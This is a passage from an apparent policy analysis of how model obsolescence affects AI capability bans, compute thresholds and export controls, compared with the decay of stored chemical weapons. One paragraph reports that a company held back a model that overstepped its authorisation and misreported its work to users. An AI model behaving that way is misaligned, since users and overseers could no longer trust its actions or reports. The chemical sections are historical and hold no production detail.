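The treaty can also create the lead. Suppose three countries have equally good models, each ten points above the permitted level. Two of them destroy theirs and the third hides a copy. The third country now leads by ten points because the others complied. The hidden model doesn't have to be recent. A model that customers abandoned two years ago becomes the best in the world if it is slightly above the permitted level and everything better is gone. A hidden stock of nerve agent would also become more valuable if rivals gave up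 theirs, but it would be breaking down.

A legal ceiling would also make the countries that comply more alike, because their developers would bunch together just below it. The same thing happens near the natural performance ceilings that Pilz and colleagues describe. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a huge budget gains almost nothing over a small one. But a developer that ignored a legal ceiling could secretly build a much better model, which is impossible with digit readers because they have almost no room to improve. Pilz and colleagues also note that in direct contests, such as financial trading, a small advantage can bring outsized rewards, and spying or war may work similarly.

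The argument is weaker for real caps, because models trained within them would still improve as algorithms and data did. Scher and colleagues, for example, would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval above 10²². If the hidden model took 100 times the permitted computation, lawful developers could match it in between one and about four years, given Barnett's range for algorithmic progress. Limits on computing power may not slow that progress much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing power past innovations needed, and concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic research in rival states, which probably have enough chips for it already.

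Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms because developers could otherwise reach dangerous capabilities without breaking the limit on computation. But the better those restrictions work, the longer a hidden model keeps its lead. So a government can't count on obsolescence to deal with cheats while it is also trying to stop the progress that causes obsolescence.

A cheat would also have trouble using its advantage. It couldn't sell access to its model and would have to run the model in places inspectors didn't visit. Compliant states could openly use far more chips. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even near a performance ceiling, large investors may be able to defend others by running more copies of a model, or faster ones. This could make up for a small gap in ability. Many copies of a weaker model help less if none of them can do the task.

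The strongest answer to the ceiling argument is to set the limit above every existing model. There would then be no banned weights to hide, and a cheater would have to train a new model, which takes a large cluster that inspectors have some chance of finding. Scher and colleagues get a similar result by letting people keep using existing models and restricting only new training. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the computation they would permit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, so people could lawfully keep using both models but not train them again. The drawback is that existing models would go out of date more slowly, which would give their owners more reason to keep them and everyone else more reason to want a copy.

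Negotiations also take time, and a capability threshold that no model has reached when talks begin may be well below the frontier when they end. If talks took two years and the best models kept improving at 14 points a year, the frontier would rise by 28 points. To stay ahead of it, negotiators would have to ban a capability level whose dangers nobody had yet seen, or persuade developers to pause during the talks.

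### Giving up one level can move the race to the next

An owner who gives up an old model because a better one has replaced it still wants the better one. If owners give up only models they have already replaced, a series of bans on outdated models could leave the competition as intense as before, but over more capable models. Each ban might even increase demand for successors, since customers who lose the old model will need another.

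There is little direct evidence that obsolescence makes a ban harder. The nearest recent case is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. Those are faults of conduct, so an equally capable but better-behaved successor could meet the standard. A company can therefore hold back one model without giving up that level of capability.

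Rivalry between states adds to the pressure. CBS News reports that opponents of a slowdown argue restrictions could let China overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues take the concern seriously, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere.

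They draw the opposite conclusion from these figures and argue that a halt has to cover everyone. In their account, companies that worry about the risks keep racing because each expects the others to continue, and Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. People who race for that reason could stop if they were confident that their rivals had stopped too. A ban on a capability level would cover the successors as well as the old model, and developers could still compete on abilities below that level.

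That reply works for a rule that binds the leading developers and that other states can check. Leading developers would give up very little under a ban on overtaken models alone, so it would be much easier to agree on, but it would leave them free to build more capable models.

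## The case for a legal limit that moves as models improve

Both cases so far take the prohibited level as given. On the third view, obsolescence is a drafting problem. A limit that makes sense when governments write it will cover the wrong models a few years later, so the law should let the limit move. The idea attracts people who want the limit to move in opposite directions. A software company wants it to rise so that an old law doesn't catch its ordinary products, while someone who fears engineered viruses wants it to fall so that developers can't reach a banned capability while staying under an outdated number.

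### Rising limits and falling thresholds

A relative limit compares each model with the best ones of its time. A law might, for example, forbid anyone to publish a model less than a year behind the frontier. If *F*(*t*) is the capability of the best model at time *t* and *d* is the required distance behind it, the law forbids everything above

$$L(t) = F(t) - d$$

*L* rises as the frontier advances. The frontier has recently risen 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so if *L* stays that far behind it, the law would stop restricting today's best model in about a year, even though the model would be as capable as it is now.

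A fixed limit forbids the same tasks for as long as the law lasts, so it has no need to move. But a compute threshold that stands in for a fixed limit does have to move. Let *C* be the number of operations needed to reach the banned capability when the law takes effect, and *e*(*t*) how many times more efficient algorithms have become since then. To keep forbidding the same capability, the threshold has to be

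$$T(t) = \frac{C}{e(t)}$$

Suppose *C* is 10²⁶ operations. Once algorithms are ten times as efficient, the same capability takes only 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold has to fall to 10²⁵. If nobody lowers it, developers can lawfully train models that would once have needed almost 10²⁷. Cheaper chips don't affect this calculation, because they don't change how many operations a capability requires.

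| What the law holds constant | What happens to the legal number | What becomes of a capability it once forbade |
|---|---|---|
| Distance behind the frontier | Rises | Becomes lawful |
| A list of forbidden tasks | There is none to change | Stays forbidden |
| A capability, by way of a compute threshold | Has to fall | Stays forbidden if someone keeps lowering the threshold |
| The compute threshold itself | Stays the same | Becomes lawful for anyone who trains efficiently |

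The last row describes what happens if legislators write a number into a law and never update it. In practice the law gets looser every year, even though it looks like the strictest option.

### A limit tied to the best published model

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Companies based in the United States or 18 trusted places, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, did not need the licence if they met security conditions. For most other destinations, the Bureau would refuse licences by default.

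The Bureau called computation "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It also explained how to count. For a simple network with *N* weights, each training example takes 2*N* operations to calculate an output and 4*N* to work out the corrections, so training on *D* examples takes 6*ND*. By that formula, a model with a trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion examples. (For a language model, an example is roughly a word or part of a word.)

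Developers could get round a simple count of training operations by training a small model on the output of a large one, and the Bureau tried to prevent this. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from another model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

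The Bureau chose not to control older models, those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered them too, so it concluded that controls would be ineffective. It expected the same of later models once they fell behind the frontier. It also exempted all published weights, because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold.

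The best open-weight model then set the limit for closed ones. A closed model needed no licence if its developer had used fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match that open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* points out that this lets the scale "float upwards" as developers publish better models. To give exporters certainty, the Bureau added that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements".

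That last condition confuses the two movements. Suppose matching the best published model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so closed models below that figure are exempt. If algorithms then become three times as efficient, 10²⁶ operations would be enough to match the published model, but the exemption would stay at 3 × 10²⁶. A developer could use the new algorithms to train a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, equivalent to 6 × 10²⁶ under the old ones, and export it without a licence. Unless somebody had published something better in the meantime, this model would be well ahead of every open one. The Bureau meant to exempt closed models that were weaker than the best open model, but because it set the exemption in operations and allowed the number only to rise, it would have exempted some stronger ones too.

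The Bureau's reason for the exemption was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. That's a good argument against spending effort on the closed model, but it doesn't show that the model has become safe. In the same document, the Bureau warned that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to all its capabilities. If the worry is such a group, a downloadable model is just as bad as a stolen one.

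An exemption like this also lets whoever publishes the strongest weights set the American limit, and that could be a Chinese company. Open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, so the exemption would probably leave only the newest closed models under control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls the rule "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions. That is a fair description of the rule as a way to stop a particular dangerous capability from spreading, but it seems too harsh for a rule meant to keep the newest models from rival armies, since even a few months' lead may matter to them.

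The same rule also set a moving limit on chips. Data-centre companies that passed a security review could install a set amount of computing power in each country outside the trusted group, and that amount rose on a published schedule. It started at 633 million units of "total processing performance" in early 2025 and reached 5,064 million in 2027, eight times as much. The Bureau had estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need and set the allowance about 12 months behind that estimate. After 2027, it planned to review the figures every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. With a published schedule, companies know in advance what they may build and there is less to argue about each quarter, but how well the limits work depends on how accurate the forecast is.

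Nobody had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have been the first export control on model weights, and the Bureau said it would not enforce the rule while it worked on a replacement.

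### How American limits on fast computers rose

American export controls had already faced this problem with computers. From the 1990s, the United States restricted sales of high-performance machines because they could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The table shows the speed above which exporters needed a licence to sell to a group of about 50 countries that included China, India and Russia.

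| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 45,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The stated reasons changed little from one increase to the next. Ordinary business machines had reached the old limit or soon would, and a foreign buyer could link many small computers to do the work of a large one. Congress slowed the process with a 1997 law that required the president to justify any increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government, and then to wait 180 days. That is a long time when a new generation of processors arrives every year or two. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

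The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in a little over six years, doubling about once a year. Processors were improving more slowly than that, so the government was probably relaxing the policy as well as keeping up with the technology. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, complained in 2002 that the administration had not fully assessed what military work the newly decontrolled machines could do. In 2006, the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure, which still appears in the export regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security amended in January 2025.

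A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could do the same weapons calculations in 2002 as in 1996. The limits rose because the controls no longer kept such machines from anyone, which would have been a poor reason to call the calculations harmless. The increases still look sensible to exporters and strategists, since a control that doesn't keep machines from anyone only hurts the country that applies it.

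### Thresholds that ought to come down

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a compute threshold that should move the other way. Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act allows such models, but their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

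The Commission may also change the threshold, or supplement it with benchmarks, as algorithms and hardware improve. The Act doesn't settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as those models improve. A Commission under pressure from developers could use the text to defend either choice.

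The case for lowering compute thresholds has become stronger since Kembery warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) that small, efficient models would fall below them. He also suggested a "slipstream effect", in which the largest models help to discover better algorithms and so reduce the compute that everyone else needs. Scher and colleagues' compute estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are no more than half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one.

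Scher and colleagues propose a halt that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European figure. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They expect that by the time any agreement takes effect, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations will be more capable, and perhaps much more capable, than one trained with that many today. So their proposal lets governments change the thresholds during the negotiations or afterwards.

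The proposed restrictions on algorithmic research serve the same purpose as lowering *T*, because they would slow the rise of *e* in the formula above. Lowering *T* brings ever smaller computer clusters under inspection, whereas restricting research means monitoring what scientists work on.

### Who decides when the limit rises

A threshold meant to hold back dangerous AI should eventually rise if people learn to build such systems safely. Finke calls the trigger for an increase a "relaxation condition", and he surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment to see how they handled the issue. None specifies a test that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose, and they mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

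START, the 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals, ran for 15 years, with an option to extend, and let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date but a similar exit, which the United States used in 2002. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty is closer to a compute threshold because it set numerical limits on future technology, such as the displacement of warships and the width of their guns. Several parties broke its spirit or its terms, and it ended after Japan gave notice.

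Finke rates the possible conditions on four qualities.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period runs out | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
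| States create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations advance | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke gives the most weight to tracking the real risk, and only progress in preparation scores high on that. But experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough, so he recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to deal with AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties can't agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice, because that is roughly how quickly a rival outside the agreement could build a large data centre.

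This approach is based on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding cuts to a protocol agreed two years later. Finke reverses the order, putting restrictions first and conditions later, because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion.

The weakness is that the limit expires unless the parties agree to extend it, so a state that wants it gone can refuse. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of states could decide instead, which would remove the veto from smaller parties but not from the United States or China. He also notes that developers who expect a limit to expire can spend its last years preparing to race.

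### Revision invites lobbying

Each revision gives the people who profit from a looser limit another chance to get one. The government raised the computer limits in every revision listed in the table above. Exporters gained from each increase, and few people had a direct financial interest in opposing it.

Lowering a compute threshold would be harder, because it can outlaw products that companies already sell and customers already use. An agency that can move the threshold both ways is therefore likely to raise it more readily than lower it. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever the condition's purpose, and thinks opponents of AI may try to keep a limit in place after it stops being useful. Someone could even cause AI incidents deliberately to prevent a relaxation.

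Governments can reduce the opportunities for lobbying by setting the limit with an automatic formula, but companies may be able to manipulate it. The American exemption used such a formula, and any company could have raised the limit by publishing a strong enough model. A formula that lowered a compute threshold every year by the measured gain in efficiency would be harder to manipulate, but it would still depend on an estimate of that gain, and estimates differ enormously. Scher and colleagues instead keep the number of decision-makers small, starting with the United States and China, so that they can change the rules quickly, although those two countries also have the most to gain from revising the rules to suit themselves.

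### Harms that do not shrink

A relative limit suits harms that depend on relative capability, such as one army's advantage over another, but not the danger that a model helps someone produce a virus.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban depends on a chemical's toxicity, the owner's purpose, and whether the type and quantity held fit that purpose, regardless of how the chemical compares with other weapons. Mustard gas is still a banned weapon, although far deadlier nerve agents overtook it decades ago. The treaty has no end date and makes no allowance for age, apart from a special category for very old munitions.

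The treaty's lists of chemicals do change. In 2019 member states added the Novichok nerve agents, a year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The general ban already covered Novichoks, so adding them did not change what was banned.

Governments could divide an AI ban in the same way. A fixed prohibition would name the forbidden capabilities. A compute threshold would only determine which models developers had to submit for testing, and a technical body could lower it as algorithms improved. A mistake in the threshold would lead to too many or too few tests, but would not make a forbidden model lawful. Lobbying would also matter less, though companies would still press for fewer tests.

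Finke thinks that a limit written in terms of capability might not need relaxation conditions, because it would describe the danger directly. His examples include systems that can copy themselves without help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. But nobody has yet specified capability levels that hold up against developers who want to get round them. The chemical treaty's purpose test doesn't solve this, because a general-purpose model has thousands of legitimate uses and its owner can truthfully name any of them.

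## How chemical agents and munitions decay in storage

How much a chemical arsenal weakens with age depends on its contents and who made it. The fullest records come from the United States, whose army stopped making chemical munitions in 1968 and then stored about 3.3 million of them for decades, mostly in bunkers it calls igloos. These shells, rockets, bombs and mines were unitary munitions, meaning they already held the finished agent. The army also stored bulk agent in steel drums called ton containers.

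Sarin, VX and mustard agent made up nearly all of the stock. Sarin and VX are nerve agents, which can kill by disrupting the nervous system. Sarin evaporates about as fast as water. VX is more toxic and evaporates much more slowly. Mustard agent blisters the skin, eyes and lungs, and can contaminate ground for a long time. A committee of the US National Research Council collected what the army knew about the agents' condition in 2004, in the National Academies' *Occurrences and Origins of Anomalies* and several companion chapters.

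### Why decay can speed up

Nerve agents break down mainly by reacting with water, according to *Advances in Metal–Organic Frameworks for the Removal of Chemical Warfare Agents*, a review of research on decontamination. The reaction produces acids, including hydrofluoric acid in the case of sarin. Sarin reacts with water faster than VX does. Mustard also reacts with water and gives off hydrogen chloride.

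The acid attacks the metal around the agent. In sarin containers it dissolved the zinc out of brass plugs, so the army had to replace them with steel ones. It also ate small holes in the aluminium warhead casings of sarin rockets. Mustard stored in steel contained about 0.2% dissolved iron when the army tested it in 1982, so it had been slowly dissolving its container.

The acid produced as an agent breaks down can also speed up the breakdown of what remains, which chemists call autocatalysis. When this happens, the agent breaks down very slowly for years, then much faster as acid builds up, and slows again only when little agent is left.

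This makes prediction difficult, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a shell loses 0.1% of its agent in its first year, and the yearly loss doubles every five years. After ten years it has lost about 2%. At that average rate the agent would last 500 years, but the loss reaches 10% after 20 years, 42% after 30 and about 85% after 35.

Nobody knows whether the American sarin would have followed such a curve. The National Academies committee noted in *Findings and Recommendations* that the data did not show leaks becoming more frequent, but warned that the sarin rockets could still be on the flat part of the curve and approaching the steep part. It advised the army to keep watching for an upturn and to destroy the sarin munitions quickly. The committee expected heat to speed up decay, but the only data, on one type of shell at one site, were too sparse to show any effect of temperature.

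### How much strength the agents lost

The army tested samples of the stored agents at different times and compared them with their original purity.

| Agent | When the army made it | Original purity | Purity in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 1953–1955 | 92% (the specification) | 81–94% |
| VX | 1961–1968 | 92–95% | 2–7 points lower by 1975 |
| Mustard | About 1945 | 94% | 50–89% in 1982 |

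Results vary widely within each row. Some batches of sarin tested above the specification, so they had probably lost very little, while others had lost more than a tenth of their strength. Mustard lost about 0.1 to 1.2 points a year over 37 years, and most samples were below 85%. An inspector who tested a few shells could therefore be quite wrong about the rest.

The figures were also old by the time the committee published them. The army's last big sampling programme had run through the 1980s. VX was 7 to 14 years old when it was tested for purity, so its small losses are weak evidence of its condition at 40.

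Purity is a better measure of an agent's military value than of its danger. Mustard at 50% purity would be much less useful to an officer planning an attack, who needs to know how much agent each shell will release, but it would still be dangerous to a worker who touched it. The products of decay can be dangerous too. *Hydrolysis-based degradation of organophosphorus nerve agents and simulants*, a review of ways to destroy nerve agents, identifies a highly toxic by-product of the reaction between VX and water.

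### Agent that would not drain

Liquid agent can thicken or solidify as it ages. Sarin can turn into a gel, probably when its breakdown products react with aluminium, and in some munitions it formed crystals. Mustard thickens into sludge. When workers tried to empty such a munition, part of the contents stayed behind as a "heel", and in the worst cases nothing drained. A plant designed to pump out liquid agent and burn it separately then had to burn the agent inside the metal body, a little at a time.

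As mustard decayed, it produced hydrogen gas in some shells and containers. The gas put them under pressure and could also explode. Some shells foamed when workers at Johnston Atoll, a Pacific island where the army destroyed part of its stock, pulled out the tube that held the explosive charge. According to the National Academies' *Operational and Risk Implications of Anomalies*, the staff redesigned their equipment to catch the foam and found that they could freeze the shells and burn them with all the mustard still inside.

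These munitions were probably less effective than when new, since a gel is harder to spread than a liquid. But they were more dangerous to take apart. For example, when thickened mustard damaged the machinery, workers in protective suits had to go in and repair it.

### How many munitions leaked

The army calls a munition or container a leaker if it finds agent escaping from it. It recorded 4,789 leakers among 3.3 million munitions from 1973 to June 2002, or about one in 690, according to the National Academies' *Tracking and Analysis of Stockpile Leakers*. The true share is a little lower, because the army put leakers into outer containers and counted a new leak whenever one of those failed. It also counted leaks from causes such as dropped pallets. Deterioration of the original munition caused 4,240 of the leaks, or about one for every 780 munitions.

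| Agent | Munitions and containers | Leaks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | 1,546,387 | 3,859 | 0.25% |
| VX | 497,175 | 273 | 0.05% |
| Mustard, crude form | 77,498 | 360 | 0.46% |
| Mustard, other forms | 1,202,080 | 297 | 0.02% |

The crude form of mustard leaked almost 20 times as often as the others. Munitions filled with the same agent also aged at different speeds, even within one country's stock. At the army's depot in Anniston, Alabama, 3.07% of the rockets filled with one variety of sarin leaked between 1992 and 2002, compared with 0.40% of those filled with another.

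The yearly counts of leaking munitions are a poor measure of how fast the stock was deteriorating, because they depended on how many munitions the army inspected and how sensitive its instruments were. The army found 516 leakers in 1981, mostly because it had inspected every munition of one suspect type at a depot in Utah. In 1984 it replaced paper tape with instruments about 8,000 times as sensitive, and the count rose from 59 to 244. The committee therefore based its analysis of trends on the years from 1992, when the methods stayed the same. It found no significant rise at Anniston. The total for all the depots seemed to rise, mainly because of munitions in Utah, where the army had destroyed all the sarin by 2002.

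Most leaks were small seepages, but in September 1993 the army told an earlier National Research Council committee that about 100 gallons of mustard had escaped from a ton container in Utah through a corroded plug, forming a pool 10 feet by 12. The National Academies' *The Unitary Chemical Agent and Munitions Stockpile* reports that the vapour could have harmed people up to 908 metres away, which was still inside the storage area, and that nobody was hurt. The committee thought that a similar leak of a volatile nerve agent might have led to an evacuation.

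The leak counts also miss agent that escapes inside a munition, since nobody can detect it without taking the munition apart. In 1985 the army estimated from a small sample that 1–3% of its M55 rockets leaked internally. Even the low end is several times the share of rockets with leaks detectable from outside.

### The M55 rocket

About half of all leaks caused by deterioration came from the M55 rocket. The army made M55s between 1959 and 1965 and still had 478,000 in 1985. Each carried about ten pounds of sarin or VX in an aluminium warhead, along with a fuse, an explosive charge and a solid-fuel motor. Aluminium gave the rocket the flight characteristics the army wanted, but sarin corrodes it, and inspectors found the first leaking rockets in 1966 (National Academies, *Effects of Degraded Agent and Munitions Anomalies on Chemical Stockpile Disposal Operations*). About 0.5% of the M55s filled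 with sarin eventually leaked, compared with 0.02% of those filled with VX.

The motor was ageing as well. Its propellant contained nitrocellulose, which slowly breaks down and gives off heat and nitrogen oxides. The oxides form acids that speed up the breakdown. Manufacturers therefore added a stabilizer, about 1.8% of the propellant, which is used up as it absorbs the oxides. Army rules required closer monitoring once the stabilizer fell to 0.5% and immediate disposal at 0.2%, because propellant had caught fire on its own in tests at about that level.

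The army stored the rockets together, almost 4,000 to an igloo at its depot in Kentucky. To see what a fire might do, it lit a small one in an igloo of rockets filled with a harmless substitute for nerve agent. After the fire had smouldered for a while, rockets exploded and blew out the door, and some flew out of the building. When the earlier committee reported in 1994, no M55 had ever ignited by itself, but the committee called the possibility "totally unacceptable".

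Analysts disagreed about how long the propellant would stay safe. Estimates of when the additive would fall to 0.5% in the worst batches ranged from 1997 to 2010, and one analyst calculated that a single rocket could in theory ignite by 2002. The analysts used much the same measurements but disagreed mainly about how quickly the additive ran out and whether the substances it turned into still gave any protection.

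### Doubts about the army's forecast

In 1993 the army told Congress that the whole stockpile would be safe to store until 2004. The General Accounting Office (GAO) asked Sandia National Laboratories, which looks after ageing nuclear weapons, to check the evidence. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1994) concluded that the prediction was questionable because the data behind it were old and limited.

The army had tested propellant when it made the rockets and had then taken a limited number of samples from the stockpile in 1980, 1985 and 1989. For some batches it had only one or two samples. It had changed its methods of collecting and analysing them in between, so nobody could tell how much of the additive had really disappeared. It also kept the samples in one central place, although the rockets themselves sat in depots with different climates. (Labelling errors had spoiled the samples from 1980,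 according to the 1994 committee.)

Sandia's most serious complaint was that the army had never sampled a leaking rocket, because it thought doing so was too dangerous. That left out the rockets in which agent might have reached the propellant or the explosives. Sandia also suspected that the army's practice of sealing leaking rockets in airtight containers could make matters worse. The containers protected people nearby but kept the agent in contact with the rocket's other parts.

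The auditors argued that the army could not know whether the forecast was right, though they did not show that it was wrong. They recommended sampling rockets at every depot, including leaking ones, and preparing a plan for getting rid of M55s in an emergency. The army had received $4.5 million for more monitoring but intended to take new samples only in Utah, where it had a building that could contain an explosion.

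### Why lightning was the bigger danger

Over the next eight years, the army brought in outside experts, ran experiments on propellant contaminated with sarin, and tested 99 leaking rockets that had spent 11 to 32 years in sealed containers. Pressure had built up in some of the containers, and the additive level had fallen further than it would have without the sarin, so Sandia's suspicion was at least partly correct.

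The army then estimated, for each depot, the chance that a rocket would ignite by itself in a given year. The committee compared these estimates with the chances that lightning or an earthquake would set one off.

| Depot | Self-ignition, leaker in a sealed container | Self-ignition, undetected leaker | Lightning | Earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anniston, Alabama | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
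| Umatilla, Oregon | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,700,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Blue Grass, Kentucky | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 3,300 |

At every depot, lightning was at least 60 times as likely as self-ignition to set off a rocket, and at Pine Bluff it was 500 times as likely. The National Academies' *Autoignition and the M55 Rocket* puts the uncertainty in these numbers at about a factor of ten, but lightning would still be the greater danger if the self-ignition figures were ten times too low. For rockets that had not leaked, the estimated chance of self-ignition was so small that the army's risk analysts would not have included it in their calculations until 2025.

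A rocket can ignite itself only if its additive runs out and heat builds up faster than it can escape, and neither had happened yet in a normal rocket. But lightning was as dangerous to a new M55 in a bunker as to an old one. Most of the risk to people living near the depots therefore came from the army keeping the rockets at all, and each extra year of storage exposed the rockets to another year of thunderstorms. Ageing added a small amount of risk, which the sealed containers increased.

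The earlier concern was still reasonable. The estimates covered only the years up to 2020, and the risk from propellant in sound rockets was rising steeply from a very low level. A 1994 army study estimated a 50% chance that a rocket would ignite by itself between 2041 and 2120. A country that expected to keep M55s for a century would have faced a much greater risk.

### Iraq's weapons and the difference a maker makes

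Iraq made chemical weapons in a hurry after it began to lose its war with Iran. It declared that it had produced about 3,850 tons of agent between 1981 and 1991 and filled about 130,000 munitions, of which it fired more than 101,000. The UN weapons inspectors' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) explains that during the war Iraq could not make chemical weapons good enough to keep as a reserve. After the war Iraq tried to improve its agents and to develop binary munitions, which mix two precursors on the way to the target, but the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

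The US Department of Defense reached a similar conclusion about Iraq's main chemical weapons site, finding that Iraq had not stockpiled chemical munitions because the product was poor and didn't last. That is an overstatement, since Iraq declared about 28,500 unused munitions in January 1991. But some of the stock was certainly in bad condition. UN inspectors estimated that one bunker held 1,000 to 1,500 sarin rockets that leaked or had other faults when American aircraft bombed the site that February, according to the Department of Defense's *The Gulf War Air Campaign*. Those rockets were probably only a few years old, while American sarin had kept most of its strength for much longer.

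Iraqi mustard lasted better. In 2006 the UN inspectors judged that some munitions left in the country might still hold fairly pure mustard, while others would contain degraded agent or only traces. The condition of the agent depended on the type of munition and agent, when Iraq filled the munition, and how it was stored. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that the molecules in the mustard it recovered had partly linked together into chains.

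American forces kept finding old chemical munitions in Iraq, and officials disagreed about how dangerous they still were. Quigley (2006), in *Munitions Found in Iraq Meet WMD Criteria, Official Says*, reported testimony to Congress about some 500 of them. Colonel John Chu, who led the army's ground intelligence centre, said that they were too corroded to use as intended, but that any remaining agent was toxic and could be lethal with long enough exposure. David Kay, who had led the search for Iraqi weapons until early 2004, told CBS News that Iraqi sarin from the 1980s was no longer dangerous and was less toxic than most things under an American kitchen sink. He thought that the mustard could still burn people but was unlikely to kill them.

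Both men overstated their claims about sarin. Chu's leaves out the dose, which matters for any poison. Kay's doesn't fit the sarin in rockets that the CIA secretly bought from an Iraqi seller in 2005 and 2006. Samples from that period were about 13% pure, compared with about 4% for samples from 2004, according to a New York Times report relayed by the news site Mic. Sarin of that purity is very weak by American standards, and nobody could have counted on it in a battle. Some of the rockets were not considered deadly, but others were full of sarin, and a person who opened one of the stronger ones without protection could have died.

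The injuries to American troops are better evidence than the testimony. Between 2004 and 2011, the troops came across about 5,000 Iraqi chemical munitions, which wounded at least 17 of them, mostly bomb disposal experts, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Intercept's *Twelve Years Later, U.S. Media Still Can't Get Iraqi WMD Story Right* (2015). Iraq had made them all before 1991.

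Mustard can remain harmful for far longer than that. Otter, Dawood and D'Orazio (2017), in *Sulfur Mustard Exposure from Dredged Artillery Shell in a Commercial Clammer*, describe a fisherman who handled a First World War-era shell that his boat had dragged from the seabed. Mustard from the shell burned his arm so badly that he needed skin grafts. The United States dumped munitions at sea until 1970, including an estimated 17,000 tons of chemical ones off its Atlantic coast. Snead, Borjan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposures to Chemical Munitions During Commercial Fishing Operations*, count three such accidents off New Jersey between 2016 and 2023, which exposed six crew members to mustard. In the most recent, a man threw a leaking munition back into the sea and spent the night in an emergency department with burns and trouble breathing. American authorities generally regard munitions that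 have been underwater this long as abandoned and too degraded to count as military weapons, and the law does not require anyone to recover them.

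## Whether decay made chemical disarmament easier

In November 1985 the US Congress ordered the army to destroy its stockpile of chemical weapons. A report on the destruction programme, The Black Vault's *A Revised Acquisition Program Baseline and Threat Assessment* (2002), says that Congress did so because of "concerns for the stockpile deterioration". (The Black Vault is a website that republishes government documents.) Congress gave the order as part of a plan to buy new chemical weapons, so this was not a simple case of ageing making a ban easier.

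### Old shells as a reason to buy new ones

The Reagan administration wanted to resume chemical weapons production, which had stopped in 1968, and make binary munitions, whose ingredients mix only in flight. After Congress had turned down its requests for three years, Reagan appointed a Chemical Warfare Review Commission in early 1985, chaired by Walter Stoessel, a retired ambassador. The eight commissioners met for two months, heard more than 75 witnesses and visited American commanders in Europe.

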